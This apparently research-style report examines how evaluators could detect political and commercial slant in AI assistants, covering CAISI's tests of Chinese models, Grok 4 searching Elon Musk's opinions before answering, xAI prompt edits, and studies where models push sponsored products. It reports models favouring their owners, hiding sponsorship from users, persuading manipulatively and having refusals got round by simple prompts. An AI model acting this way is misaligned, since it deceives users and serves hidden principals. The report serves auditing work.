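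| Published | Model | Main subjects of the evaluation | CCP narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, security, adoption | English and Chinese |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, adoption | English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | Not measured |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, security, safeguards | Not measured |
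| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber capability | Not measured |

Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. NIST's news list has an entry for it, but the list does not make clear whether the institute brought the measure back.

CAISI gave no reason for leaving narratives out of its V4 Pro assessment, and the problem does not seem to have gone away. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), an independent test of whether models assist with information operations, compares how often each model complies with harmless political requests and with requests involving claims critical of China. Those claims also appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for the requests critical of China than for the harmless ones. The smaller V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of the harmless requests and 18 per cent of those critical of China. Ten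 of the 19 models tested showed a drop of less than 10 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the requests critical of China than with the harmless ones.

*InfoOps Bench* measures something different from the CCP alignment score. Under CAISI's published definition, a model that declines to discuss Tibet could score well because it has not repeated a talking point, unless the graders count the refusal itself as one. A good test for slant would record refusals separately.

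### What the Chinese tests prove about feasibility

Within about three months of the Action Plan, a government institute built a test of political slant, ran it on seven models and published the results. It then extended the test to two more languages. This shows that an AI safety institute has the technical ability to do this kind of work, and can do it without secret access to the models. The institute also tested GPT-5 and Opus 4, which are American, but only for slant towards a foreign government.

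But China was about the easiest case the institute could have picked. It knew whose interests to suspect, and the Chinese Communist Party states its positions publicly. Chinese regulation also gives developers a strong reason to build in the slant. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, AI services must register with the country's internet regulator before a public launch, and developers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered.

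DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The institute could download them and run the models on its own computers, so it didn't need DeepSeek's permission. It also had no early access to lose, unlike with Google or OpenAI.

Downloading the weights has a drawback, though, because most people use a model through a company's app or website. According to the GLM-5.2 assessment, the developers' own services might have given different results, particularly on security and safeguards. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the same applies to political slant, since R1 gave unusual answers to questions about China but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Ticong concludes from the institute's local tests that DeepSeek's censorship is part of the model itself. That is probably true of some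 of it, but the Amazon result suggests that how a company runs a model can make a large difference. The institute would need to test both the downloaded model and the finished service.

The findings caused the institute no political trouble at home. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, greeted them by declaring that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The institute has since published results that flatter Chinese companies, which counts against any suspicion that it found what Lutnick wanted because it works for him and must promote American standards abroad. In 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2. However, it has not yet had to publish a political finding that embarrasses an American company.

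### Who chose the talking points

The CCP alignment score depends on a list of claims that someone judged to be CCP talking points and that NIST calls inaccurate and misleading. NIST says the institute developed its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies but doesn't name them in its announcement. So outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the list came from historians, diplomats or intelligence officers.

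This hardly matters for many questions. Soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989, and a model that says otherwise is wrong whoever wrote the list. Other questions are harder. One test question in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), a study of differences between AI models, asks whether Taiwan exists as a sovereign nation. Taiwan governs itself, but few countries formally recognise it as a state, and the United States is not one of them. A careful answer would mention both facts, and a strict grader might mark the lack of recognition as a CCP talking point. If the institute's set contains many questions like this, some of the American models' 2 to 3 per cent could be accurate statements that the Chinese government also makes.

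Publishing the questions and talking points would let outsiders check for such problems, but it would also let developers train their models to pass. CAISI could publish a sample and keep the rest secret. It could also commit to a set of questions before seeing any results, as it did with its capability benchmarks for V4 Pro.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* tries to do without reference answers. The researchers asked R1 and a group of other models 100 questions on topics sensitive in China, and measured how far each model's answers differed from the rest. R1 stood out in all ten categories. They then asked 100 questions on sensitive American topics, where no model stood out, so R1's answers did not differ on political topics in general.

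This avoids the argument over who writes the talking points, but the choice of comparison models matters just as much. Most of them were Western, and the researchers acknowledge that a different set of models could have produced a different result. The method also cannot detect a slant that all the models share, such as the liberal lean that Aldahoul and colleagues found in all five of the newer models they tested.

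### Slants that nobody listed

The China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) criticises people who test Chinese models by asking about famous taboos. It argues that Chinese propaganda aims at "guiding public opinion", not just deleting forbidden subjects. A model could discuss Tibet at length, repeat none of the listed claims, and still leave the reader with a one-sided picture through what it mentions. The assistant that gives one sentence to unproven allegations about its maker's chief executive is selective in the same way.

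A slant might appear in the code a model writes rather than in its opinions. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that 19 per cent of the code it asked R1 to write contained vulnerabilities. When the instructions mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 per cent contained severe vulnerabilities. This does not show that anybody at DeepSeek intended to give Tibetans worse code, but 190 questions about history and politics would not have revealed the problem.

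Testers can widen the search by drawing questions from a broad source, as the researchers did with Chinese-language news, instead of from a list of expected taboos. They can also compare a model's internal activity with another model's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* describes a tool that learns to represent both models' activity in common terms and picks out features found in only one, without needing a list of suspected slants. In DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, the tool found features that the paper identifies as alignment with the Chinese government.

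To test whether these features affect what the models say, the researchers turned each one up or down in small steps and asked the models 30 neutrally worded questions on topics such as media freedom and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Another model graded the answers for censorship and agreement with the government.

A person still has to interpret the features, which is easier when everyone already suspects Chinese state influence. The method also needs white-box access. The institute has that for any model it can download, but in the GLM-5.2 assessment it used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services.

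### What a matching set for American models would need

The institute could adapt its Chinese test to the journalist's case without inventing a standard of neutrality. It would take the chief executive's talking points from his public statements and his lawyers' court filings, do the same for several other executives, and ask every major model about all of them. Let a(M, X) be the average percentage of executive X's talking points that model M goes along with. If M is the company's assistant, X its boss, O the other executives and R the rival assistants, a measure of favouritism would be

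excess = [a(M, X) − a(M, O)] − [a(R, X) − a(R, O)]

Suppose the company's assistant accepts 30 per cent of its own boss's talking points and 12 per cent of the other executives', while rival assistants accept 15 and 11 per cent. The gap is 18 points for the company's assistant and 4 for its rivals, so the excess is 14 points. Subtracting the rivals' gap matters because the boss may have a better defence than the other executives, in which case even an unbiased model would accept slightly more of his talking points.

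The institute would also need a list of facts that a fair answer should include, such as court rulings against each executive, because it could not detect omissions using the talking points alone. For phones, it could replace the executives' statements with the manufacturers' marketing claims and check them against independent reviews. It would have to ask its questions in several languages and test the assistants that people actually use. This work would not be much harder than what it did for DeepSeek.

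Testing for slant in American politics would be harder. The institute could take talking points from both main parties, but someone would have to decide which claims were misleading. Some of those claims would come from the White House, so the institute would be judging its own superiors. It didn't have this problem when it tested Chinese models, because it and its superiors were on the same side.

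The agreements that NIST announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI show little sign of covering tests for slant. NIST said they were for national security testing, which the institute's remit directs towards cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The agreements are also voluntary, so testing a model for loyalty to a company's owner would presumably require that company's consent.

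Government purchasing may also lead the institute to examine American models' political answers. The institute has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement, and federal buyers have separate rules on "unbiased AI".

Under the White House accord of September 2026, American companies also agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems are working as their designers intended, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An auditor applying that standard would have to pass an assistant that played down a chief executive's lawsuits on his orders.

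## Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

In July 2025, Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. Users found the problem and made it public, and xAI, which said it hadn't wanted this, changed the model's instructions within a week. Even an auditor who checked only whether the model worked as its designers intended would have failed it.

### The one-word question

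xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July. By Friday the data scientist Jeremy Howard had posted a video in which he asked the model whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and told it to answer in one word. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering 'Sensitive' Questions*, a caption reading "Considering Elon Musk's views" appeared while the model worked. Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts on X, his social network, and 35 web pages, and then answered "Israel". Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations referred to Musk's views, as MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports. At least 25 of the web pages must therefore have been about Musk too.

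*Grok* (Willison, 2025) documents a second test in full. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, paid $22.50 for a month's subscription and got the same behaviour on his first attempt, with a question that did not mention Musk. The app displayed the model's reasoning, which began with a statement that Grok had no personal opinions. The model then searched the web for Musk's stance, and searched X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Its reasoning included a line about looking at Musk's views "to see if they guide the answer", and its final answer was "Israel".

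Reporters found the same thing on other subjects. TechCrunch, a technology news site, saw Grok search for Musk's views on American immigration policy. *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, a story by the news agency AFP that eNCA published, describes what Grok did when asked whom it supported for mayor of New York. Grok read the polls and then Musk's posts, which didn't mention the election. It still warned that the proposals of one candidate, Zohran Mamdani, "could conflict with Elon's vision".

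Grok did not always consult Musk's views. In AFP's tests it left Musk out of most answers, and a question about the best type of mango did not lead it to search his posts either. When one user asked the one-word question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

xAI responded by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its assistant. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) dates the changes. By 13 July the prompt said that forming preferences from the developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that xAI was working on a fix to the underlying model. On 15 July xAI gave its explanation. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but it knew that xAI had built it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk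 had said in order to align itself with the company. A new line in the prompt required independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

A copy of a later Grok prompt, posted on elifuzz, still includes an instruction not to search for or rely on Musk's beliefs when someone asks the model for its opinion on a contentious topic. Either xAI had not trained the tendency out of the model or it was keeping the instruction as a precaution.

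### An instruction or an inference

The obvious suspicion was that someone at xAI had told Grok to consult Musk's views. TechCrunch suggested the company might have designed the model to consider its founder's politics.

Willison doubted it. Grok readily repeated its system prompt when he asked, and the prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. For controversial subjects, it instructed the model to find sources representing all parties. The search tool's instructions did not mention Musk either. Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its builder and Musk as xAI's owner, so when asked for its opinion it searched for Musk's. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later.

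The effect of the question's wording supports him. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. If Grok had been instructed to consult Musk's views on contested subjects, it should have done so for both questions. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, thought the model took "you" to mean xAI's leadership. The run that ended in "Palestine" also suggests that the reading of "you" mattered, because the model took it to mean Grok and looked up what Grok had said before.

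But this evidence is not conclusive. Later that week, xAI blamed antisemitic posts by Grok on a set of instructions, and Willison pointed out that one line of them was missing from the prompts xAI had published. Outsiders therefore could not be sure that they had seen everything the model was told. Training may also have played a part. Tim Kellogg, a software architect, told the Associated Press that the behaviour seemed "baked into the core of Grok". If xAI had rewarded the model during training for answers that Musk would like, the model might have learned to look him up without a written rule. Nobody outside xAI could check, because the company had published no system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model. The most likely explanation is still that the model inferred it should look him up, though this is also the explanation that suits xAI best.

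A tester who looked only for intent would probably have passed Grok 4, even though its answer to the user with the one-word question started from Musk's posts. The tester would have read a prompt that called for sources from all sides. If they had asked Grok whether it had instructions to consult Musk, as AFP did, it would have denied it, perhaps truthfully. The engineers could also have said honestly that they hadn't planned for Grok to consult Musk's posts.

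The problem isn't limited to xAI. Any assistant that knows who made it and can search the web could make the same inference, and could start doing so after an update that nobody meant to be political. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, by Kwon and colleagues, counts only deliberate loyalties as secret loyalties, but it uses Grok 4 to illustrate the danger "whether deliberate or not". It calls for tests that compare a model's treatment of one possible principal at a time with its treatment of similar people or companies. Testers can make this comparison without knowing whether anyone intended the model to favour that principal.

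### In plain view, but not disclosed

Grok 4's slant was not fully covert, since any subscriber who opened the reasoning panel could watch it search for Musk's views. But xAI had not told users to expect this, Musk had promised them a "truth-seeking" AI, and someone who read only the answer would not have known where it came from.

How much a person could see also depended on the product. xAI sold Grok 4 to software developers through an API, which let them build the model into their own products, and Willison notes that the API hid the reasoning. If a newspaper had used it to build an assistant for its readers, neither the newspaper nor the readers would have seen the reasoning behind an answer. The slant would have been covert for them, even though a subscriber to xAI's own app could have exposed it in a minute.

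The logs prove that Grok looked up Musk's views, but it is less clear how far those views changed its answers. It might have answered "Israel" anyway. To find out, a tester would have to ask the same questions many times, with and without Musk's posts blocked, and compare the answers. Willison did not do this, and a single subscriber could not easily have done it.

### xAI's other explanations

In February 2025 users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. This is very close to the case of the journalist whose assistant plays down its maker's lawsuits, except that here somebody had written the order down. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who had come from OpenAI changed the prompt without approval.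 He added that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see its instructions to Grok.

In May, Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, where Musk grew up, in unrelated conversations. xAI again said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, this time to make Grok give a specific answer on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that the company said this broke its policies and promised more transparency. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* adds that, according to internal documents seen by Business Insider, xAI was building its own bias into its guidance for data annotators, who label training examples. If so, reading the system prompt would reveal only part of the company's influence on Grok.

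Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, so the changes of early July were not the work of a rogue employee. By 6 July the prompt told the model to be politically incorrect. The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), so an owner who edits a prompt does not fully control the model's answers. The Times also found that a version sold to businesses without the public prompt gave more neutral answers. An institute that tested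 only that version would have underestimated the slant.

That same week, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. xAI apologised and blamed an outdated instruction, not the model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The company said it had found the lines responsible by experiment, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Ian Bicking, whose objection Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the prompt, because a small change of wording does not push other companies' models into Nazism. His point is a good one, since a prompt can only set off behaviour that the model is capable of.

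Months later Grok ranked Musk above Isaac Newton and Jesus. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had set out to provoke such answers. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* agrees that this explains some of the answers. It also describes how users in August 2026 made Grok post false and violent statements about Musk by writing the statements into their own profiles and asking Grok to repeat them. Testers therefore have to know what the user typed before they blame a company for a strange answer about its boss.

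Grok's output also reaches people who never ask it anything, through Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) finds that Grokipedia's entries on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament tend to rely on weaker sources than Wikipedia's. The entry on Keir Starmer says that he drew criticism, as head of the prosecution service, for low prosecution rates in child sexual exploitation cases. Musk has made the same accusation. The paper also reports, only as an impression, that Grok's edits gave controversies more prominence.

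Most of these episodes began with a change to the instructions given to a model already in public use. To catch them, an institute would have had to keep testing the live product, or at least require a company to report each change.

### Whether an institute's tests would have shown it

Tests for catastrophic risk would almost certainly have missed Grok 4's habit of searching for its owner's opinions. The habit appeared when the model could search the web and someone asked for its own opinion on a contentious question. Testers checking for catastrophic risk ask about making toxins or breaking into networks, not about whom the model supports, and they may well run those tests without web search.

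xAI's own testing offers no more comfort. The company released Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless" and cited the searches for Musk's views as an undocumented behaviour that came to light after release, according to Fortune (2025). A framework that xAI published later judges the risk of losing control of a model partly by how often it is dishonest, with a limit of 50 per cent. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI soon released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. Even a strict limit would not have helped here, because Grok was perfectly frank in its reasoning about whose posts it was reading.

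The American institute's test of Chinese models comes closer to catching this kind of slant, but its graders look for Chinese Communist Party talking points in the answers. They would have noticed Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions only if they had happened to read the logs.

A suitable test would have been simple. A tester could write 100 contested questions in two wordings, "who do you support" and "who should one support", and add 100 ordinary questions like the one about mangoes. They would put all 300 to the finished app, save every search, and count how often the model looked up Musk and how often it looked up other well-known people. If the model looks up Musk with probability p on each contested question, and the tester asks n of them, the chance of seeing it at least once is

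1 − (1 − p)^n

If Grok 4 restricts a search to Musk's account on only 5 per cent of questions, asking 50 questions gives a 92 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. One such search would justify a closer look, because it is hard to explain as an accident when the question does not mention Musk.

The computing would have cost little. xAI charged developers $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) that Grok 4 read and $15 per million that it wrote. If Grok 4 had read 20,000 tokens and written 2,000 for each question, each would have cost 9 cents and the whole set $27, before any search fees. Because the API didn't show Grok 4's reasoning, the tester might have had to type the questions into the app instead, which would have taken a few days.

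Researchers at Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran a similar test before the 2026 American midterm elections. They asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The researchers also recorded the models' searches and found that Grok used a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of its answers, while GPT often searched for the Democrat and sometimes overlooked the Republican.

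Parikh then switched off web search for a sample of 30 races, the kind of comparison missing from the Grok 4 tests. Grok refused to choose in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three, so its Republican lean had come from what it searched for and where. GPT still picked Democrats in 24 races. OpenAI objected that most people use the ChatGPT app, which declined to recommend a candidate when the researchers asked it directly. The Grok app also declined, though Parikh said simple prompts got round both refusals.

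The study does not show that Grok 4.7 was deferring to Musk, who has spent heavily on Republican campaigns. It also cannot rule out that an instruction shaped Grok's answers. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. An institute with more than black-box access could ask to see that text. Grok's developer did not comment by the deadline.

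### Why outsiders were so quick

Almost every circumstance helped outsiders catch Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions within two days of its release. The app showed its searches, a subscription was cheap, and people were already watching because of the scandal over the antisemitic posts. Musk is also famous for his opinions and publishes them on the network that Grok searches. Users would have little to screenshot if a company hid its model's reasoning, or if its chief executive rarely said anything in public for the model to look up.

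A model that learned its owner's views in training can favour them without searching for them. GPT's choices with the web switched off show how strong a bias can be even when no search log would reveal it. xAI's remedy could even make detection harder, because a model that has stopped looking up Musk's views may still favour the ones it learned in training.

Judging the case was easy once the evidence was out. Nobody had to define a neutral position on Israel, because xAI had said that Grok should not take its opinions from Musk. An institute could judge other cases the same way, by holding companies to their public promises. It would have more to lose than Howard or Willison, though, because it depends on xAI's goodwill for early access. A report on Grok 4's searches might have done that relationship little harm, since xAI called them a fault and moved quickly to correct them. A report that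 Grok had been instructed to ignore criticism of Musk would have been much more awkward to publish.

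## Assistants that favour their maker's or an advertiser's products

People who ask an assistant which phone to buy need advice that does not depend on who built the assistant or who paid for a mention. Researchers have found little sign that models promote their makers' other products when given no commercial instructions, but most models will promote a sponsor's product if the company running them suggests it.

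### Models and their own makers

In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Tapan Parikh, who led the study of Grok's and GPT's election choices, also asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product, from running shoes to banks. When asked for an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92 per cent of their answers, and other companies' models did so in 15 per cent. This favouritism did not extend to other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did.

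On this evidence, an assistant does not automatically favour its maker's phones. Parikh's questions were very short, though, and gave no details about the buyer, so a longer conversation might go differently. He also discloses that Claude helped him run the study, which tested several Claude models.

Models have other brand preferences. They mostly named Nike when Parikh asked for a running shoe brand, and Brooks when he asked for a recommendation. He traced such preferences in three open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. In all three, the preference grew during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train a model towards the better one in each pair. The probability of picking the recommended brand over the famous one rose by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet when Parikh searched 260,000 of one model's training pairs for advice about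 these products, only three of the better answers named the brand that models recommend.

Another of the three models was trained on answers that GPT-4o had rated. This moved its picks about 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. A brand preference may therefore pass unintentionally from one company's model to another's, and a tester with white-box access who searched the training data for brand names would probably miss it.

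Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, show why testers also need to test the product that people use. They gave models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and told them to write one of the names beside each word. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favoured itself over Claude on 90 per cent of the words. Through the API, the figure was 51 per cent, about what chance would produce.

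The API version apparently had no information about which model it was. When the researchers added one line identifying it as ChatGPT, the preference returned, and when the line identified it as Gemini, it favoured Gemini. An institute that tested only the API version could have missed substantial favouritism in the product.

The results for chief executives were less consistent. GPT-4o favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman even when it identified as ChatGPT. But it favoured Altman on 38 per cent of the words in that case, compared with 9 per cent when it identified as Gemini, so identifying correctly did shift its choices towards its maker's boss.

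To test something closer to a buying decision than word lists, Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and a Gemini model to rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot, each with some link to one of the AI models. By the researchers' measure, the ratings favoured the option linked to the model's assumed identity 66 per cent of the time. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but telling the models to be neutral barely reduced them. A hospital that asked an assistant which AI system to buy could get slightly slanted advice that nobody planned.

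### Models with a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The standing instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritise certain airlines that paid the site a commission. When a customer asked for a flight, the model had to recommend either a sponsored one or a similar one at little more than half the price.

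Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 per cent. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a bias towards particular airlines cannot explain the result.

They then varied the commission and the customer's wealth, to see which of the two the models responded to. Their formula for the probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight is equivalent to

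P = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β(c_s − c_n)/w + γ·r·c_s))

where c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. The number α measures how ready the model is to recommend a sponsor in any case, β how much it cares about the extra cost to the customer, and γ how much it cares about the commission. Most models responded to the cost, but their response to the commission was patchy. They seem to have followed the suggestion without working out what would earn the company most, although models that nearly always chose the sponsor had little room to respond to a higher commission.

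In another experiment, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. They did not misstate its price, duration or stopovers, so they would all have passed a test that checked only their facts. But on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the least willing to recommend the expensive flight, almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored alternative.

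Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the work in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) with ten open models and two older ones from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent. Asking for a table is easy for anyone who thinks of it, but it doesn't help everyone. When the researchers told the two OpenAI models to promote payday lenders, both did so to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

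Maier and colleagues also made mistakes that a government tester could easily repeat. In their first attempt, the sponsored flight appeared to be chosen only 4.7 per cent of the time, because the model that graded the answers ran out of space before it gave a verdict. Another error made models look almost perfectly open about sponsorship, because the grader had seen the word "sponsoring" in their private reasoning, which the customer never sees. An institute that accused a company of favouritism would need to publish its code as well as its results.

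Capability tests would hardly detect this favouritism. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing models to serve advertisements lowered their scores on some benchmarks by only about 2 per cent.

The slant can also come from the shop rather than the model. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests AI agents that shop on a user's behalf. GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low setting, made the best purchase every time in a neutral shop, but only 63.3 per cent of the time when the shop gave some products sponsored positions. Moving a worse product into a sponsored position raised its purchases from none to 48 out of 60. A company that ran both the assistant and the shop could sell more of its own phones without changing the model, and an institute that tested only the model would find nothing wrong.

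### What buyers choose and what they notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five recent models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so a reader who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

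Afterwards they asked the readers whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. The last column of the table gives the average share of each reader's answers that were right, counting readers who noticed nothing as zero.

| How the sponsored books appeared | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
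| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position alone had little effect, but persuasion made people nearly three times as likely to choose sponsored books as they were with the search page. The labels and the warning did not significantly change what people chose, in the statistical sense. This casts doubt on consumer law's heavy reliance on disclosure.

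The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly, but praise did not predict success. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. An assistant could treat rival phones the same way without saying anything false about its maker's phones. Salvi and colleagues caution that the models chose these tactics themselves, so the link between the tactics and success may not be causal.

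Readers could keep their book or take a dollar. Those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books they had sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. The result may not apply to a phone or a mortgage, because a book costs a few dollars and each reader had only one short session. Fewer than a quarter of the readers whom an unlabelled chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias, which suggests that regulators should not expect many complaints.

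### Advertising in the large chatbots

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) distinguishes advertisements that appear beside an answer from those that shape the answer itself. The companies that run the big chatbots have so far promised to use only the first kind.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT told people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. Users of the free version and of Go, the cheapest subscription, may now see a labelled advertisement below an answer. OpenAI selects it based partly on the context and intent of the current conversation and, for users who allow personalisation, on their wider use of ChatGPT.

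OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the model's answers.

Other companies have different official policies, which *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares. Anthropic has promised to keep advertisements and unsolicited product placements out of Claude. Perplexity lets users buy products through its assistant, but says that advertisers cannot pay to appear among the related products. Google also shows advertisements in its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Maier and colleagues note that it extended these advertisements to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December.

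The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users cannot check such promises because they have no access to the training data. In March 2026, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. But if most people don't notice when a chatbot is promoting a product, their trust is weak evidence that it isn't doing so.

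The temptation to mix advertising into answers is growing. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by 21 October 2026 ChatGPT carried advertisements in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. The advertising business had reached a pace of $1 billion a year by August, and in September OpenAI began testing agents that businesses sponsor. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach consumers. Even with a clear label, a sponsored agent that talks to a buyer would be much closer to Salvi's persuasive chatbot than to an advertisement in a box under the answer.

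### A test in which only the brand varies

The most direct way to check for product favouritism is to describe the same product under two brand names and see whether the assistant recommends one more often. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) did this with web pages. The same page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one, even after it was rewritten to appeal to AI search engines.

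Models may favour a famous brand because it is famous, so a tester would have to give rival assistants the same pairs of products and subtract their preference, as in the test for favouring a chief executive. Some pairs should also contain products that differ in quality. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), known brands dominated when products were otherwise identical, but not when quality differed at all. Testing identical products is the best way to reveal a slant, but it exaggerates how much the slant matters in a real shop.

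How many questions would the tester need? Let p₁ be the proportion of prompts in which the assistant recommends a phone under a neutral brand, and p₂ the proportion under its maker's brand. The number of prompts for each brand is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. To detect that the maker's brand raises recommendations from 50 to 60 per cent, the tester needs about 390 prompts for each brand. Detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent takes about 1,560 prompts for each. Salvi and colleagues aimed for 400 people in each group to detect a difference of about 10 points. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model and conditions, enough to detect differences of about 20 points but far too few to detect a subtle tilt.

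The prompts have to be independent. A tester who asked one question 1,560 times would learn about that question but very little about phone advice in general. Comparing each prompt with its own twin usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because some requests favour the phone whatever its brand.

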